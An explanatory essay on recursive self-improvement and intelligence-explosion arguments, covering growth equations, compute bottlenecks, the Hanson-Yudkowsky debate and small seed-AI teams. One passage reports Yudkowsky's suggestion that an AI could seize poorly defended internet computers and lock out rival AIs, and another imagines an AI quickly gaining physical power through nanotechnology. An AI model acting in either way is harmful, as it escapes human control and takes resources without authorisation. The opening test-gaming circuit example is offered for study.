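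A program can pass a valid test and still fail in conditions the test didn't cover. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, recall an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary search had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. It passed the test but would presumably have failed in a room without those computers. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that even extensive testing is not enough when a mistake could be catastrophic, and that people also need to understand why a system should keep working in other conditions.

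*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that better measurements alone can't close the gap, because programs that refer to themselves can defeat a general test. It constructs these programs using Kleene's recursion theorem, much as the short proof of Rice's theorem does. Restrictions on the problem, such as a finite list of possible changes and a time limit on each evaluation, close the gap. A computer can then settle every question by running the evaluation to its end, but this doesn't show what a change would do after the time limit.

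*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts a similar restriction, replacing full certification of a successor with approximate trust over a limited period. If each rewrite had a 0.1% risk of a harmful change, a period of 100 rewrites would carry about a 10% risk, so someone would have to inspect the program before letting it begin the next hundred.

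## When does self-improvement compound?

A program can make only sound changes and still stop improving. Yampolskiy's self-optimizing compiler never makes a mistake, but it soon runs out of improvements. To become a superintelligence, a weak program must first be able to improve itself at all. Its gains must then increase its research ability faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. It also needs enough computing power and the other resources that research uses up.

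### A simple growth equation

The race between ability and difficulty fits into one line:

dI/dt = c·I^k.

In the equation dI/dt = cI^k, I is the program's ability, dI/dt is the rate at which it rises, and c sets the overall speed. The exponent k describes how much ability helps with further improvement. Doubling I multiplies the rate by 2^k, so the rate rises by 41% if k = 0.5, doubles if k = 1 and quadruples if k = 2.

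Let I = 1 be the ability of one of the program's builders, and let c = 0.1.

| k | Ability after 10 units of time, starting from 1 | Time needed to grow from 0.1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 13.7 units |
| 1 | 2.72 | 23 units |
| 2 | diverges | 90 units |

The first two rows look similar, but after 100 units the program with k = 0.5 has an ability of 36 and the one with k = 1 has reached 22,000. With k = 2, the solution is I = 1/(1 − 0.1t), which passes every finite level before t = 10. If that program starts at 0.1 instead, it takes 90 units to match a single builder's ability, which then diverges at t = 100.

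The last column shows a problem for seed AI. A high k makes an explosion possible, but it also slows down a program that starts out weak. A program with a tenth of a builder's ability then improves at only a hundredth of the speed.

The equation illustrates the idea but does not predict anything. Nobody has measured k for a self-improving program, it may not stay constant, and no real ability becomes infinite. The value of k also depends on the scale used to measure ability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. A program that gains 100 points every year improves at a constant rate on the Elo scale, so k = 0. But its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow by about 78% a year, and on that scale k = 1.

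### Builders in the loop

People also work on the program, at least in the beginning. If their effort, H, simply adds to the program's own, the equation becomes

dI/dt = c·(H + I)^k.

Suppose ten builders (H = 10) start with a core of ability 0.1, and k = 1. The builders alone would raise its ability by 1 per unit of time, and the core's help initially increases that rate to 1.01. After 0.85 units, the core is as able as one builder and does an eleventh of the work. Its contribution matches theirs after 6.8 units, when its ability, I, reaches 10. Bostrom calls this point the crossover, because from then on the core's own work drives most of its improvement. Without the builders, the core would have taken 46 units to reach the same ability.

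Even this probably overstates the core's contribution, because it assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is wrong, a core far less capable than its builders may contribute almost nothing to the hard parts of the work, however many copies they run.

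In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom puts the same race into a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the skilled effort put into improving the system by its builders, the rest of the world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve further. Suppose the system does all the work and its effort rises in proportion to I. If recalcitrance stays constant, k = 1. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to I, it cancels the growth in effort and k = 0. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, k = 2.

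Bostrom had no measurements of recalcitrance, but he gave reasons why it might be low around human level. A program that learned to read as well as people do could quickly absorb the contents of the internet, and its owners could buy it more computers. If a single missing insight had been holding the system back, finding it might produce a large jump. Foundation models have already used up much of the gain from reading, since they train on a large share of the internet's text long before they can do research.

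### Yudkowsky's chain reactions

Yudkowsky argued in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) that a process that is good at developing other processes should either stall or explode when it is applied to itself. He thought progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely. In the growth equation, steady exponential growth requires k to be exactly 1, and there is no obvious reason why it should be.

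*Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) uses bonds to explain what recursion means. If a man earning $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year, he has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but only once. If he instead puts $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, his investment grows by 4% a year, and each year's gain is larger than the last. A self-optimizing compiler is like the first bond, because optimizing itself improves it only once.

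Yudkowsky proposed testing for strong feedback by giving a process a sudden windfall and seeing how much its rate of progress changes. He imagined giving Intel's chip engineers computers from ten years in the future. They normally doubled the power of their chips every 18 months, and he guessed that the better computers might cut this to 17. The feedback from chips to chip design was therefore weak.

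Suppose the engineers are simulations running on the chips they design. After 18 months the chips are twice as fast, so the engineers think twice as fast and the next doubling takes nine months, then four and a half. Any number of doublings would take less than 36 months in total. If someone gave these engineers chips from six doublings ahead, their progress would speed up 64 times.

Yudkowsky did not consider this scenario realistic, and it does not cover minds that are smarter as well as faster. He also had no data from Intel. One reader objected that engineers could not design modern chips on old computers, and he replied that they would manage with clusters of slower machines. The economist Robin Hanson objected that several factors can reinforce one another without making growth accelerate. Yudkowsky agreed that feedback can even slow growth if the returns are poor enough. The essay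 therefore explains what a high k would do, but gives little evidence that an AI would have one.

He looked for such evidence in a later report. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking ability a system gets by investing its thinking in better algorithms or more hardware. Like Turing, he used a nuclear reactor as a comparison. In the first one, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, just enough for the reaction to sustain itself. (He also wrote this number as k, but it is a multiplication factor and not the exponent above.) He then described three possibilities:

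- **Fizzle, with a factor below one.** Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computation for each equal step in performance. If 1,000 units of work return only their logarithm, 6.908, then reinvesting this return raises it to 6.915, and the next round adds almost nothing.
- **Combustion, slightly above one.** The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, although many clever people keep reinvesting what they discover.
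- **Explosion, well above one.** Human evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. People also built science and computers with unchanged brains, whereas an AI could improve its own.

Yudkowsky called his own summary of the evolutionary evidence "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence does suggest that better brains did not become drastically harder to find, at least over the range it covers. But natural selection works on whole populations and does not improve when the brains it produces do. The evidence therefore bears on recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, but doesn't show how much a cleverer designer would gain.

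The economic evidence is less favourable than it looks, because the number of researchers grew along with the economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady progress required ever more research effort. With a fixed number of researchers, the equivalent of k was well below 1.

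### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers laid out Good's reasoning as an argument with three premises in *The Singularity* (2010):

1. There will be AI at the human level.
2. If there is, there will be AI above the level of the most intelligent person.
3. If there is, there will be AI as far above people as people are above mice.

He added the condition that no disaster, decision to stop or other obstacle prevents this. The third premise depends on what he called the proportionality thesis. In the version that Yudkowsky quotes, an increase of δ in a system's intelligence produces an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If each generation can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 25th successor is nearly 11 times as intelligent as the first machine. But as with Good's argument, total growth stays limited if the gains shrink too quickly.

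Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality was that small differences in design ability among people seem to have large effects. For example, Turing helped invent the computer, while most people invent nothing important. This is weak evidence, because Turing worked in a new field with many easy discoveries left, and comparing people at one moment cannot show whether later discoveries become harder.

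Chalmers also noted that intelligence might not correlate with the ability to design better systems. Yampolskiy calls this the correlation obstacle. A program might become steadily better at writing software without improving at anything else that people care about.

### Hall's threshold

If a smooth equation describes self-improvement, even the weakest program can make some progress. Hall asked whether there is instead a threshold, which he called universality, above which a learning system can improve itself without limit. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee. If a similar barrier applies to software, a program that starts too far below it will get stuck rather than improve slowly.

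Hall considered several arguments against any such universal learner. No known animal, including humans, improves itself without limit. Every learning system also has built-in biases about what to look for. Strong biases help it learn quickly but restrict what it can learn, while weak ones keep it from making progress on large problems.

Hall was persuaded that universality is possible by the example of science. Individual scientists get old and set in their ways, but others overturn their theories, and he saw no limit to what the scientific community could eventually learn. A machine with human-level intelligence could imitate the whole community. Hall suggested that the average person might fall just below the threshold for universality and that a research scientist, with an IQ of about 140, might be above it.

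The IQ figure is little more than a guess, and science may have a limit that no one has seen yet. But the argument makes it easier to separate the speed of thinking from its quality. A program that thinks like an average person, but a thousand times faster, might do a lot of routine work and still never find the idea needed for a better design.

Hall concluded that AIs would have to match research scientists and form a community before self-improvement could take off. He thought this would be slow, partly because he expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. Programming turned out to be one of the first skilled jobs that AI could do well, so this reason for expecting a delay is now much weaker.

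### Limits on self-improvement

Yampolskiy collected arguments for a ceiling on self-improvement. Physics limits how much computation a given amount of matter can do. Some problems, such as checkers, leave no room for improvement because a computer has already worked out perfect play. Neither argument gives a value for k, and the physical limits are so far away that a program could become vastly superhuman before reaching them.

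Matt Mahoney makes another argument. Suppose a program rewrites itself repeatedly without taking in any outside information. The first version and the instruction "run this until it has rewritten itself a million times" then completely describe the millionth version. The number one million takes only about 20 bits to write, so the shortest description of the millionth version is at most slightly longer than that of the first. In general, n rewrites add at most about log n bits.

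This limits what a program can learn in isolation more than it limits what the program can do. A short program may contain a very good method that takes a lot of computation to find. A real system can also learn from experiments and data, which add information the first version lacked.

The most serious obstacle for a seed AI may be what Yampolskiy calls the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. As the program becomes more capable, it also becomes more complicated, and the difficulty of understanding itself may grow faster than its intelligence. In the growth equation, k would then fall as I rises. A small program might understand all of its own code at first and lose that understanding as it grows.

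Yampolskiy also reports that nobody knows the minimum intelligence or code length needed to start the process. He speculates that the intelligence would have to be about human level. If so, builders would have to bring the program to that level themselves, as in the example with ten builders.

### When research needs computers

All these accounts treat research mainly as thinking, but AI researchers also have to run experiments, and a cleverer program does not automatically get more computers for them. Suppose that research can go only as fast as the scarcer of two inputs, thought and experiments, and that the available computers can keep up with a program of ability 2 but no more. With k = 2 and a start at 1, the program reaches 2 at t = 5. From then on, unless it gets more computing power, it improves at a constant rate of 0.1 × 2² = 0.4. At t = 10, when its ability would otherwise have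 become infinite, it is only 4.

Thought may be able to replace some experiments, since a good researcher can choose them carefully or learn from small ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, build this possibility into an equation for the quality of AI algorithms, A:

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ.

K is the computing power available for research, and L is the total labour of people and AI systems. Better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers, so L grows with A. The function F combines K and L, and θ sets the overall speed. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress, and λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work.

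If labour can readily replace computing power, F eventually grows in proportion to A, and the exponent corresponding to k is φ + λ. If it can't, the fixed computing power caps F and the exponent falls to φ. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, for example, the exponent drops from 1.2 to 0.5, so growth slows instead of exploding. Whitfill and Wu think it fairly implausible that φ exceeds 1, since a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

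Researchers used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily thought and computing power can replace each other in AI research. They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if one input can readily replace the other. The elasticity was 2.58 when they counted raw computing power. It was about zero when they instead counted the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models, which would mean that extra thought is useless without extra experiments.

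The data are too poor to decide between these results. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption matters most for the second result, because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance.

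### Estimates from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues add up the feedback loops that connect algorithmic progress today to progress tomorrow. One loop is direct, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. Another runs through AI, since better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help to find better algorithms. Suppose the direct effect is 0.5, a 1% improvement in algorithms makes models 0.6% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.7%. The total is

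0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.92.

Progress accelerates by itself only if this total exceeds 1. In this example it is below 1, so growth would slow unless people added more researchers or computers.

Cunningham and colleagues applied the condition to real systems using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many benchmarks. They calculated that each additional point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% to meet the condition. They estimated the actual increase at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report, and found signs that this figure has been rising. The current loop therefore seems too weak to sustain an acceleration, though both numbers are rough.

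Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of such work that a given computer can do. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and no task can replace another, even infinitely fast AI makes research at most ten times faster, because people still have to do the remaining tenth. Capability alone is not enough either, because a fixed stock of computers is spread over more and more tasks. An explosion requires the returns to both kinds of progress to exceed 1.

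Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency estimate means that doubling the cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep progress going. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs over their plausible ranges, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even if both conditions hold.

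These calculations apply to the whole research process at AI companies, and a single program might behave differently. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows how, using a model in which a reproduction number measures whether a small gain leads to a larger or smaller gain in the next round of development. Suppose a gain could raise later research productivity by 12%, 75% of this benefit survives testing and deployment, and further progress meanwhile becomes 10% harder. The reproduction number is 0.12 × 0.75 ÷ 0.10 = 0.9, so the effect fades. If 90% survived, the number would be 1.08 and the effect would grow.

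In the simplest version of the model, more money or computing power speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress is not evidence of compounding. Burtsev also finds that gains can compound across an industry even if they would die out in each laboratory on its own. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 and each also gains 0.4 from the other's advances, the combined number is 1.1, which is high enough for gains to compound.

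### How long each round takes

In the growth equation, every gain takes effect immediately. In practice, a better model can help with research only after people or other programs have trained and tested it. Ord calls the time taken by one cycle of improvement the "generation time" and shows that it largely determines how explosive the growth can be.

If the program's ability changes only once per unit of time, with k = 2 and c = 0.1 as before, it goes from 1 to 1.1, then 1.22, then 1.37. At t = 10 it is 6.13 instead of infinite, and five steps later it is about 16,250. This growth is still faster than any exponential, but ability remains finite at every date. It could become infinite by a finite date only if the time between changes shrank towards zero quickly enough to fit infinitely many rounds into a finite period, which Ord considers highly unlikely.

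The loops also differ in length. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology takes decades, improving a model's main training takes months, and editing a scaffold can take seconds. A program that rewrites only its scaffold therefore has the shortest generation time, but Ord expects it to run out of gains soon if the underlying model stays the same. He thinks it more plausible that progress starts at the pace of human research, speeds up as AI shortens the generation time, and settles into faster exponential growth before levelling off.

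He also warns that measurements over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out an explosion, since returns may change at higher levels of ability. Even without an explosion, progress could become hard to manage. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as humans make in a decade.

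## Why a seed AI seemed to need only a few builders

If a program's gains compound, the people who start it do only a small part of the total work. It is tempting to conclude that there need not be many of them. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. People write only the core.
2. The system produces the rest of its ability.
3. The hard part of writing the core is insight, and a larger staff doesn't produce insight faster.
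4. The builders can buy or rent the hardware.
5. The first system past the threshold of self-improvement needs no further help.

Beyond the first two premises, the size of the team depends on how much of the work people must do before the program can take over. Suppose writing a complete mind by hand would take 3,000 person-years, as it would have for Turing's sixty programmers. Ten people could get the program to the takeover point in three years if it came after 1% of the work, but they would need 150 years if it came halfway through.

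The third premise matters most because it alone limits how much human work the core needs. Experience with ordinary software gives it some support. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in 1975 that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, partly because they all have to coordinate. Five people form 10 pairs who may need to talk, while fifty form 1,225. But Brooks also thought small teams were too slow to build very large systems. OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years, and he estimated that even ten exceptional programmers would have needed about ten years.

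John McCarthy, another founder of AI research, joked that the field needed 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. Yudkowsky quoted this in *The Plan to Singularity* and hoped to contribute "1.0 Drexlers" himself, a unit named after Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology. He kept the 0.3 Manhattan Projects in his estimate, which would be about 39,000 people, since the original project employed roughly 130,000.

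### A mind too complex for one project

In the first version of the plan, Yudkowsky rejected the idea that a small team could build a seed AI. He wrote that no single project with realistic funding could develop a true mind, because it would use up its resources on a few simple algorithms and rudimentary tools. He thought the founders of AI had planned small projects for very weak computers and had therefore adopted theories that implied such projects could succeed.

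He proposed instead to spread the work across an industry. His model was the Web, where small teams had written the core protocols and everyone else had supplied the pages. Volunteers would help develop Aicore as open-source software, as they had with Linux. Companies would adopt it because it made their own software cheaper to write, and would then have a reason to improve it. He expected a venture capitalist to insist on secrecy, which would leave the project with ten full-time developers instead of one full-time developer and a thousand volunteers. At two hours a week each, the volunteers would do as much work as fifty full-time staff.

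Yudkowsky also wanted an industry because it would be faster. He feared that nanotechnological weapons might destroy humanity and wanted the seed AI to come first. He had set 2010 as his target date, but thought the real deadline might be closer to 2005. He thought an institute with a couple of dozen people could probably reach the goal eventually, but perhaps not in time.

He described what the institute could do at each level of funding:

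| Funding | What it would support |
|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | A legal nonprofit with no money for projects |
| Roughly $100,000 to $1 million | One or two projects, with at least two full-time developers |
| Roughly $10 million | Development teams, writers and a paid promoter, and perhaps a minimal Elisson project |
| $100 million to $1 billion or more | Enough to finish the seed AI, possibly before the weapons arrived |

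Yudkowsky warned that these figures might not even be the right order of magnitude. He had found little data on what nonprofits cost to run. One of his few reference points was the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology charity that had spent $404,000 in 1997.

Yudkowsky planned to work on Aicore himself while one other developer worked on the Flare language. His best guess was that the project needed about $100,000 to begin and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. The $300,000 comes to $50,000 per developer per year, with nothing left for the institute's legal costs. He wrote that two full-time programmers were unlikely to bring about the Singularity, but they were supposed to produce something that would attract volunteers and larger donors. With no money, three part-time volunteers could start, but progress would be "pretty slow".

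These sums leave out the computer for the final run. Yudkowsky thought the institute might already own adequate hardware, or might rent some for a few days for "a couple of million bucks". If no adequate computer existed, the researchers would keep working and try again when a better one appeared. The rental would cost about seven times the three-year budget, but far less than the machine Good had described.

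Yudkowsky's fifth premise was that an AI more intelligent than people would need only a small laboratory in the institute's basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. He guessed that it would develop full molecular nanotechnology in a couple of days, or a couple of weeks at most, but added that he was no expert in nanotechnology and might be completely wrong. If he was right, the builders would need no factories or workforce to give the AI power over the physical world.

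### The change of plan in 2000

When Yudkowsky replaced the open-source plan with a private research team, he said the main reason was that he understood seed AI better. He had already believed that a seed AI would eventually improve itself without help, that its builders could probably rent the hardware, and that the ideas he had were enough to begin. But he now thought that turning those ideas into a working core would take much less work, so a research team could do what he had expected to require an industry.

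The figures of $100,000 and $300,000 come from the open-source plan, not the later private project. His 2002 design also seems hard for a very small team to build. It called for many interacting subsystems and a long series of training tasks. One person might devise the theory behind them, but somebody would still have to build and debug them all.

### What the early teams built

Webmind Inc. tried something similar with many more people. *The Webmind AI Engine* (Goertzel, 2001), written by the company's co-founder, describes how the company turned an incomplete mathematical design into detailed software between 1997 and 2000. At its peak, the AI team had 50 scientists and engineers on four continents. The company closed in late March 2001, after three and a half years, when investors lost interest in technology start-ups. If the team had been at its peak size throughout, it would have put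 in 175 person-years, about 29 times the work in Yudkowsky's three-year budget.

Self-rewriting came late in Goertzel's plan. The first version would hold simple conversations in English, learn what information its users wanted, predict economic and financial data, and adjust its own settings. Goertzel expected to finish it within 18 to 24 months if the remaining team found funding. A couple of years later, it would be able to rewrite its source code, and its intelligence would then grow exponentially. On that schedule, self-rewriting would have begun by about 2005.

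Goertzel's reasons for building a whole mind at once also make the work hard to divide. He wrote that such a system is difficult to program and debug because each part gets much of its meaning from interacting with the others. A programmer who improves the language module, for example, may have to understand how memory and reasoning use its results. Adding staff may therefore help only a little, but a small team could take a very long time to build the core.

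Goertzel and some of his colleagues continued their work at a new company, Novamente, which had a smaller team and paid for much of its research with applied software projects. In 2008 Novamente released part of its code as the open-source project OpenCog. Neither Novamente nor OpenCog produced a program that rewrote itself into a superintelligence.

Peter Voss, whom Goertzel described in April 2001 as a freelance AI theorist, founded Adaptive AI that year. Voss thought so few people were building general intelligence because 80% of AI researchers did not want to, 80% of the rest came under pressure from journals and funders to do something else, and 80% of those who remained had the wrong basic ideas. This leaves 8 out of 1,000 researchers. He added that nearly all of those lacked the resources to carry out their ideas. His company's technology eventually went into SmartAction, which automates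 customer service calls.

The Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, began with money from the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. It did not build a seed AI. Yudkowsky became more worried that such a machine would be dangerous, and the institute turned from trying to build one to studying how to make one safe.

These outcomes do not prove that a small team must fail, since all of the teams may have had the wrong design. But they do show a practical problem with relying on insight, because a team cannot tell whether its idea is right until it has built enough of the system to test it. For a general mind, that may be most of the work. In 2001, Goertzel called the correspondence between the structures of a mind and those of a computer program "crystal clear", but he did not yet have a complete mind to test it on.

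### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson argued that useful ability comes mostly from a large amount of accumulated knowledge, which a small team cannot produce alone. He and Yudkowsky debated this on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to refine them in private until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools often improve one another, but the gains usually run out quickly. He counted at most three times in history when such gains had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

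His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better tools for its own work, then use those tools to build even better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's group gave a famous demonstration of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The group had correctly foreseen much of modern computing and was many years ahead. But the tools did not make it radically more productive, even at improving tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

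Hanson doubted that a few more insights would have saved Engelbart, even if he had travelled forward in time to see modern software. Most tools also need "thousands of small insights" that build up over time among the many people who make and use them. For example, an inventor may think of the word processor in an afternoon, but learning how it should handle footnotes, damaged files and foreign alphabets takes years of user complaints.

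Hanson also listed conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead of the others. One is what he called lumpy design, where quality depends on a few crucial choices. Suppose instead that quality depends on 1,000 small choices, and that every team has an even chance of getting each one right. An average team gets 500 right. A very lucky team, two standard deviations above the average, gets about 532, a lead of only 6%. If everything depends on one choice, a team that gets it right may have a working product while the others have nothing. The third premise therefore assumes that designing a mind is very lumpy.

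A leader also has trouble staying ahead if competitors can copy one another's discoveries or all depend on the same suppliers. Suppose a project does a thousandth of the world's AI research and its output doubles every year relative to everyone else's. It would take about ten years to match the rest of the world combined, and secrets rarely last that long. If its output doubled every week, it would take only ten weeks. Hanson's conclusion fails only if the project grows faster than its discoveries spread.

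Hanson found further support in Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 after his work on EURISKO. Lenat had concluded that "architecture is overrated" and that AI programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. His staff wrote down common-sense facts by hand, hoping that Cyc would eventually know enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. The plan resembled a seed AI in that people would write only the beginning and the system would acquire the rest, but Lenat expected the beginning to be enormous and to take a great deal of labour. Hanson admired the result and argued that if Lenat was right about architecture, a sudden takeoff caused by a better architecture was less plausible.

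### Yudkowsky's replies in 2008

Yudkowsky accepted all of Hanson's conditions and added others, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Engelbart's tools helped people write and share documents but did not change their brains. An AI that improved its own thinking would be improving the hardest part of the work.

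Hanson was not convinced that AIs would have a greater cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools. He and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what human evolution shows. Yudkowsky pointed out that people can do vastly more than chimpanzees, though the brains of both are built on much the same plan, and took this as evidence that a modest improvement in architecture can matter enormously. Hanson thought the change was a one-time gain that let people accumulate culture, which then supplied most of their ability.

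The comparison supports Yudkowsky on one point, because a chimpanzee raised among people still does not learn to do science. But a person raised without culture does not do science either, so the comparison does not show that a new architecture could manage without a culture's accumulated knowledge, and an AI would have to get that knowledge from somewhere.

Yudkowsky also raised the possibility that an AI could take over poorly defended computers on the internet and then keep other AIs out. This would make the fourth premise easier to satisfy, since the builders would have to pay only for the hardware that got the AI started. But the AI would have to be very capable before it acquired the extra computers.

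### Bostrom's conditions for a small project

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that AI might require a very large research programme or might be within reach of a small group, and he did not rule out a lone programmer. He thought the size of the team would depend on the kind of seed AI. A small team is plausible if the seed AI is a simple system that depends on getting a few basic principles right. The project will probably be large if the system has many parts that people must tune to work together, or if it needs a lot of hand-made content.

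By that test, Yudkowsky's 2002 design and Cyc both look like large projects. The best candidate for a small project would be a short program that learns both its structure and its content from experience, which is closer to what Turing hoped for.

Bostrom also suggested that one person or a small group might supply only the last critical idea, after scientists around the world had developed the others over decades. Open publication makes this more likely, because anyone can then use most of the earlier work. But if a thousand researchers publish 99 of the 100 ideas needed and three programmers add the last one, it is misleading to say that three people built the machine.

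### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that the result favoured his side of the debate. The program had one neural network, no hand-designed features and no examples of human play, yet it surpassed the best human players after three days of training. DeepMind's program became stronger when its designers discarded all the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over centuries.

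As Yudkowsky remembered it, Hanson held that no single laboratory should be able to get far ahead, because adapting AI to a new task would require many components from specialised companies. Yudkowsky noted that AlphaGo Zero had not needed such a market, and that Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human in about two years, without rewriting themselves. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress, since reality had been more extreme than his own position.

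The example supports Yudkowsky's view that architecture is important, but it is much weaker evidence that a small group can compete. He mentioned that the program used only four of Google's special processors, called TPUs, but that was the hardware for playing. During the three days of training, it played 4.9 million games against itself at about 0.4 seconds a move. At 200 moves a game, these would take more than 12 years to play one after another, so DeepMind had to run about 1,500 games at once. Yudkowsky himself suggested that others might be unable to copy the program because they lacked Google's processors or DeepMind's expertise.

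Go is also unusually easy to learn in isolation. The rules are exact and a computer can determine who has won, so a program can generate as much experience as it needs. A program learning medicine or diplomacy cannot do this. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go was a closed system but thought Hanson would now have to claim that the outside world contains facts that even a very fast AI could not learn quickly.

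Hanson answered that a narrow program built mainly from one simple tool offers little evidence about broad ones. To judge how complex a general intelligence has to be, he said, it is best to look at how complex the most general existing systems are. That was reasonable in 2017. Foundation models have since provided the kind of evidence he asked for, and it partly contradicts both his view and the one he was answering.

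Foundation models learned from ordinary human writing, while Cyc took about 2,000 person-years of work without reaching the point where it could learn the rest by reading. Hanson had expected AIs that could use Cyc's database to arrive well before AIs that could use ordinary writing. According to a comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate, his view implied that deep learning could not work at all, because intelligence would need custom engineering for each skill. Hanson might not accept that interpretation, but general learning procedures clearly needed much less of this engineering than he had expected.

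He was right, however, that the content matters. A foundation model gets much of its ability from text that millions of people wrote, which its builders needed but did not have to write themselves. Training on that text also takes a great deal of computing power. The 2008 argument was mostly about insight and content, but the cost of training has since become a more obvious obstacle for a small team, so the fourth of the five premises is probably the weakest today.

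### The conversations of 2021

By 2021 the main opponent of the idea of a sudden takeoff was Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as taking over the gradualist side from Hanson, whose expectation that the first AIs would be uploaded human brains had come to look less likely. In a 2018 essay, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the economy. If so, by the time a small team built its machine, much richer competitors would have systems almost as good.

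Yudkowsky replied in conversations with Christiano and others, published in late 2021. He argued that an AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability of an AI with all 20. He compared this to business, where he could not think of an earlier company with 95% of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value. The comparison is not very strong, because a company with a slightly better service can win almost all the customers, so Amazon's value does not show that its ideas worked ten times as well as its rivals' ideas.

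Under his argument, one missing idea could still give a project a large lead, but he no longer imagined that project as small. In one scenario, DeepMind uses an AI internally to help with a dozen other experiments. A later version works on itself and becomes much better at designing AI, so the excited staff give it ten times as much computing power. In another passage, a company's board is so impressed by a result that it spends $100 million on making the company's AI larger, more than 300 times what he had wanted for the first three years of the Singularity Institute.

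He also revised his view of what had to come before self-improvement. Deep learning had become more general than he had told Hanson to expect, and had done so faster and earlier. He was still confident that an AI somewhat above human level could improve itself into a superintelligence, and he thought the threshold might be below human level for a system with separate parts that it could test one at a time. But he now conceded that training larger systems for longer might be enough to bring an AI to that threshold.

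In 2022, Nate Soares wrote that the important conclusion from recursive self-improvement was that a sufficiently intelligent AI would soon leave people far behind. He added that this did not mean people should expect a seed AI. He thought self-improvement would be easier to start in a cleanly designed mind than in a huge, opaque model, but AI development did not seem to be heading towards clean designs. Opaque models might therefore become dangerous before they did much to rewrite themselves.

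## Self-rewriting programs that have been built

Since 2023, researchers have built several agents that edit their own scaffolds and then score higher on tests. A typical agent starts as a few short files around a foundation model that another organisation trained.

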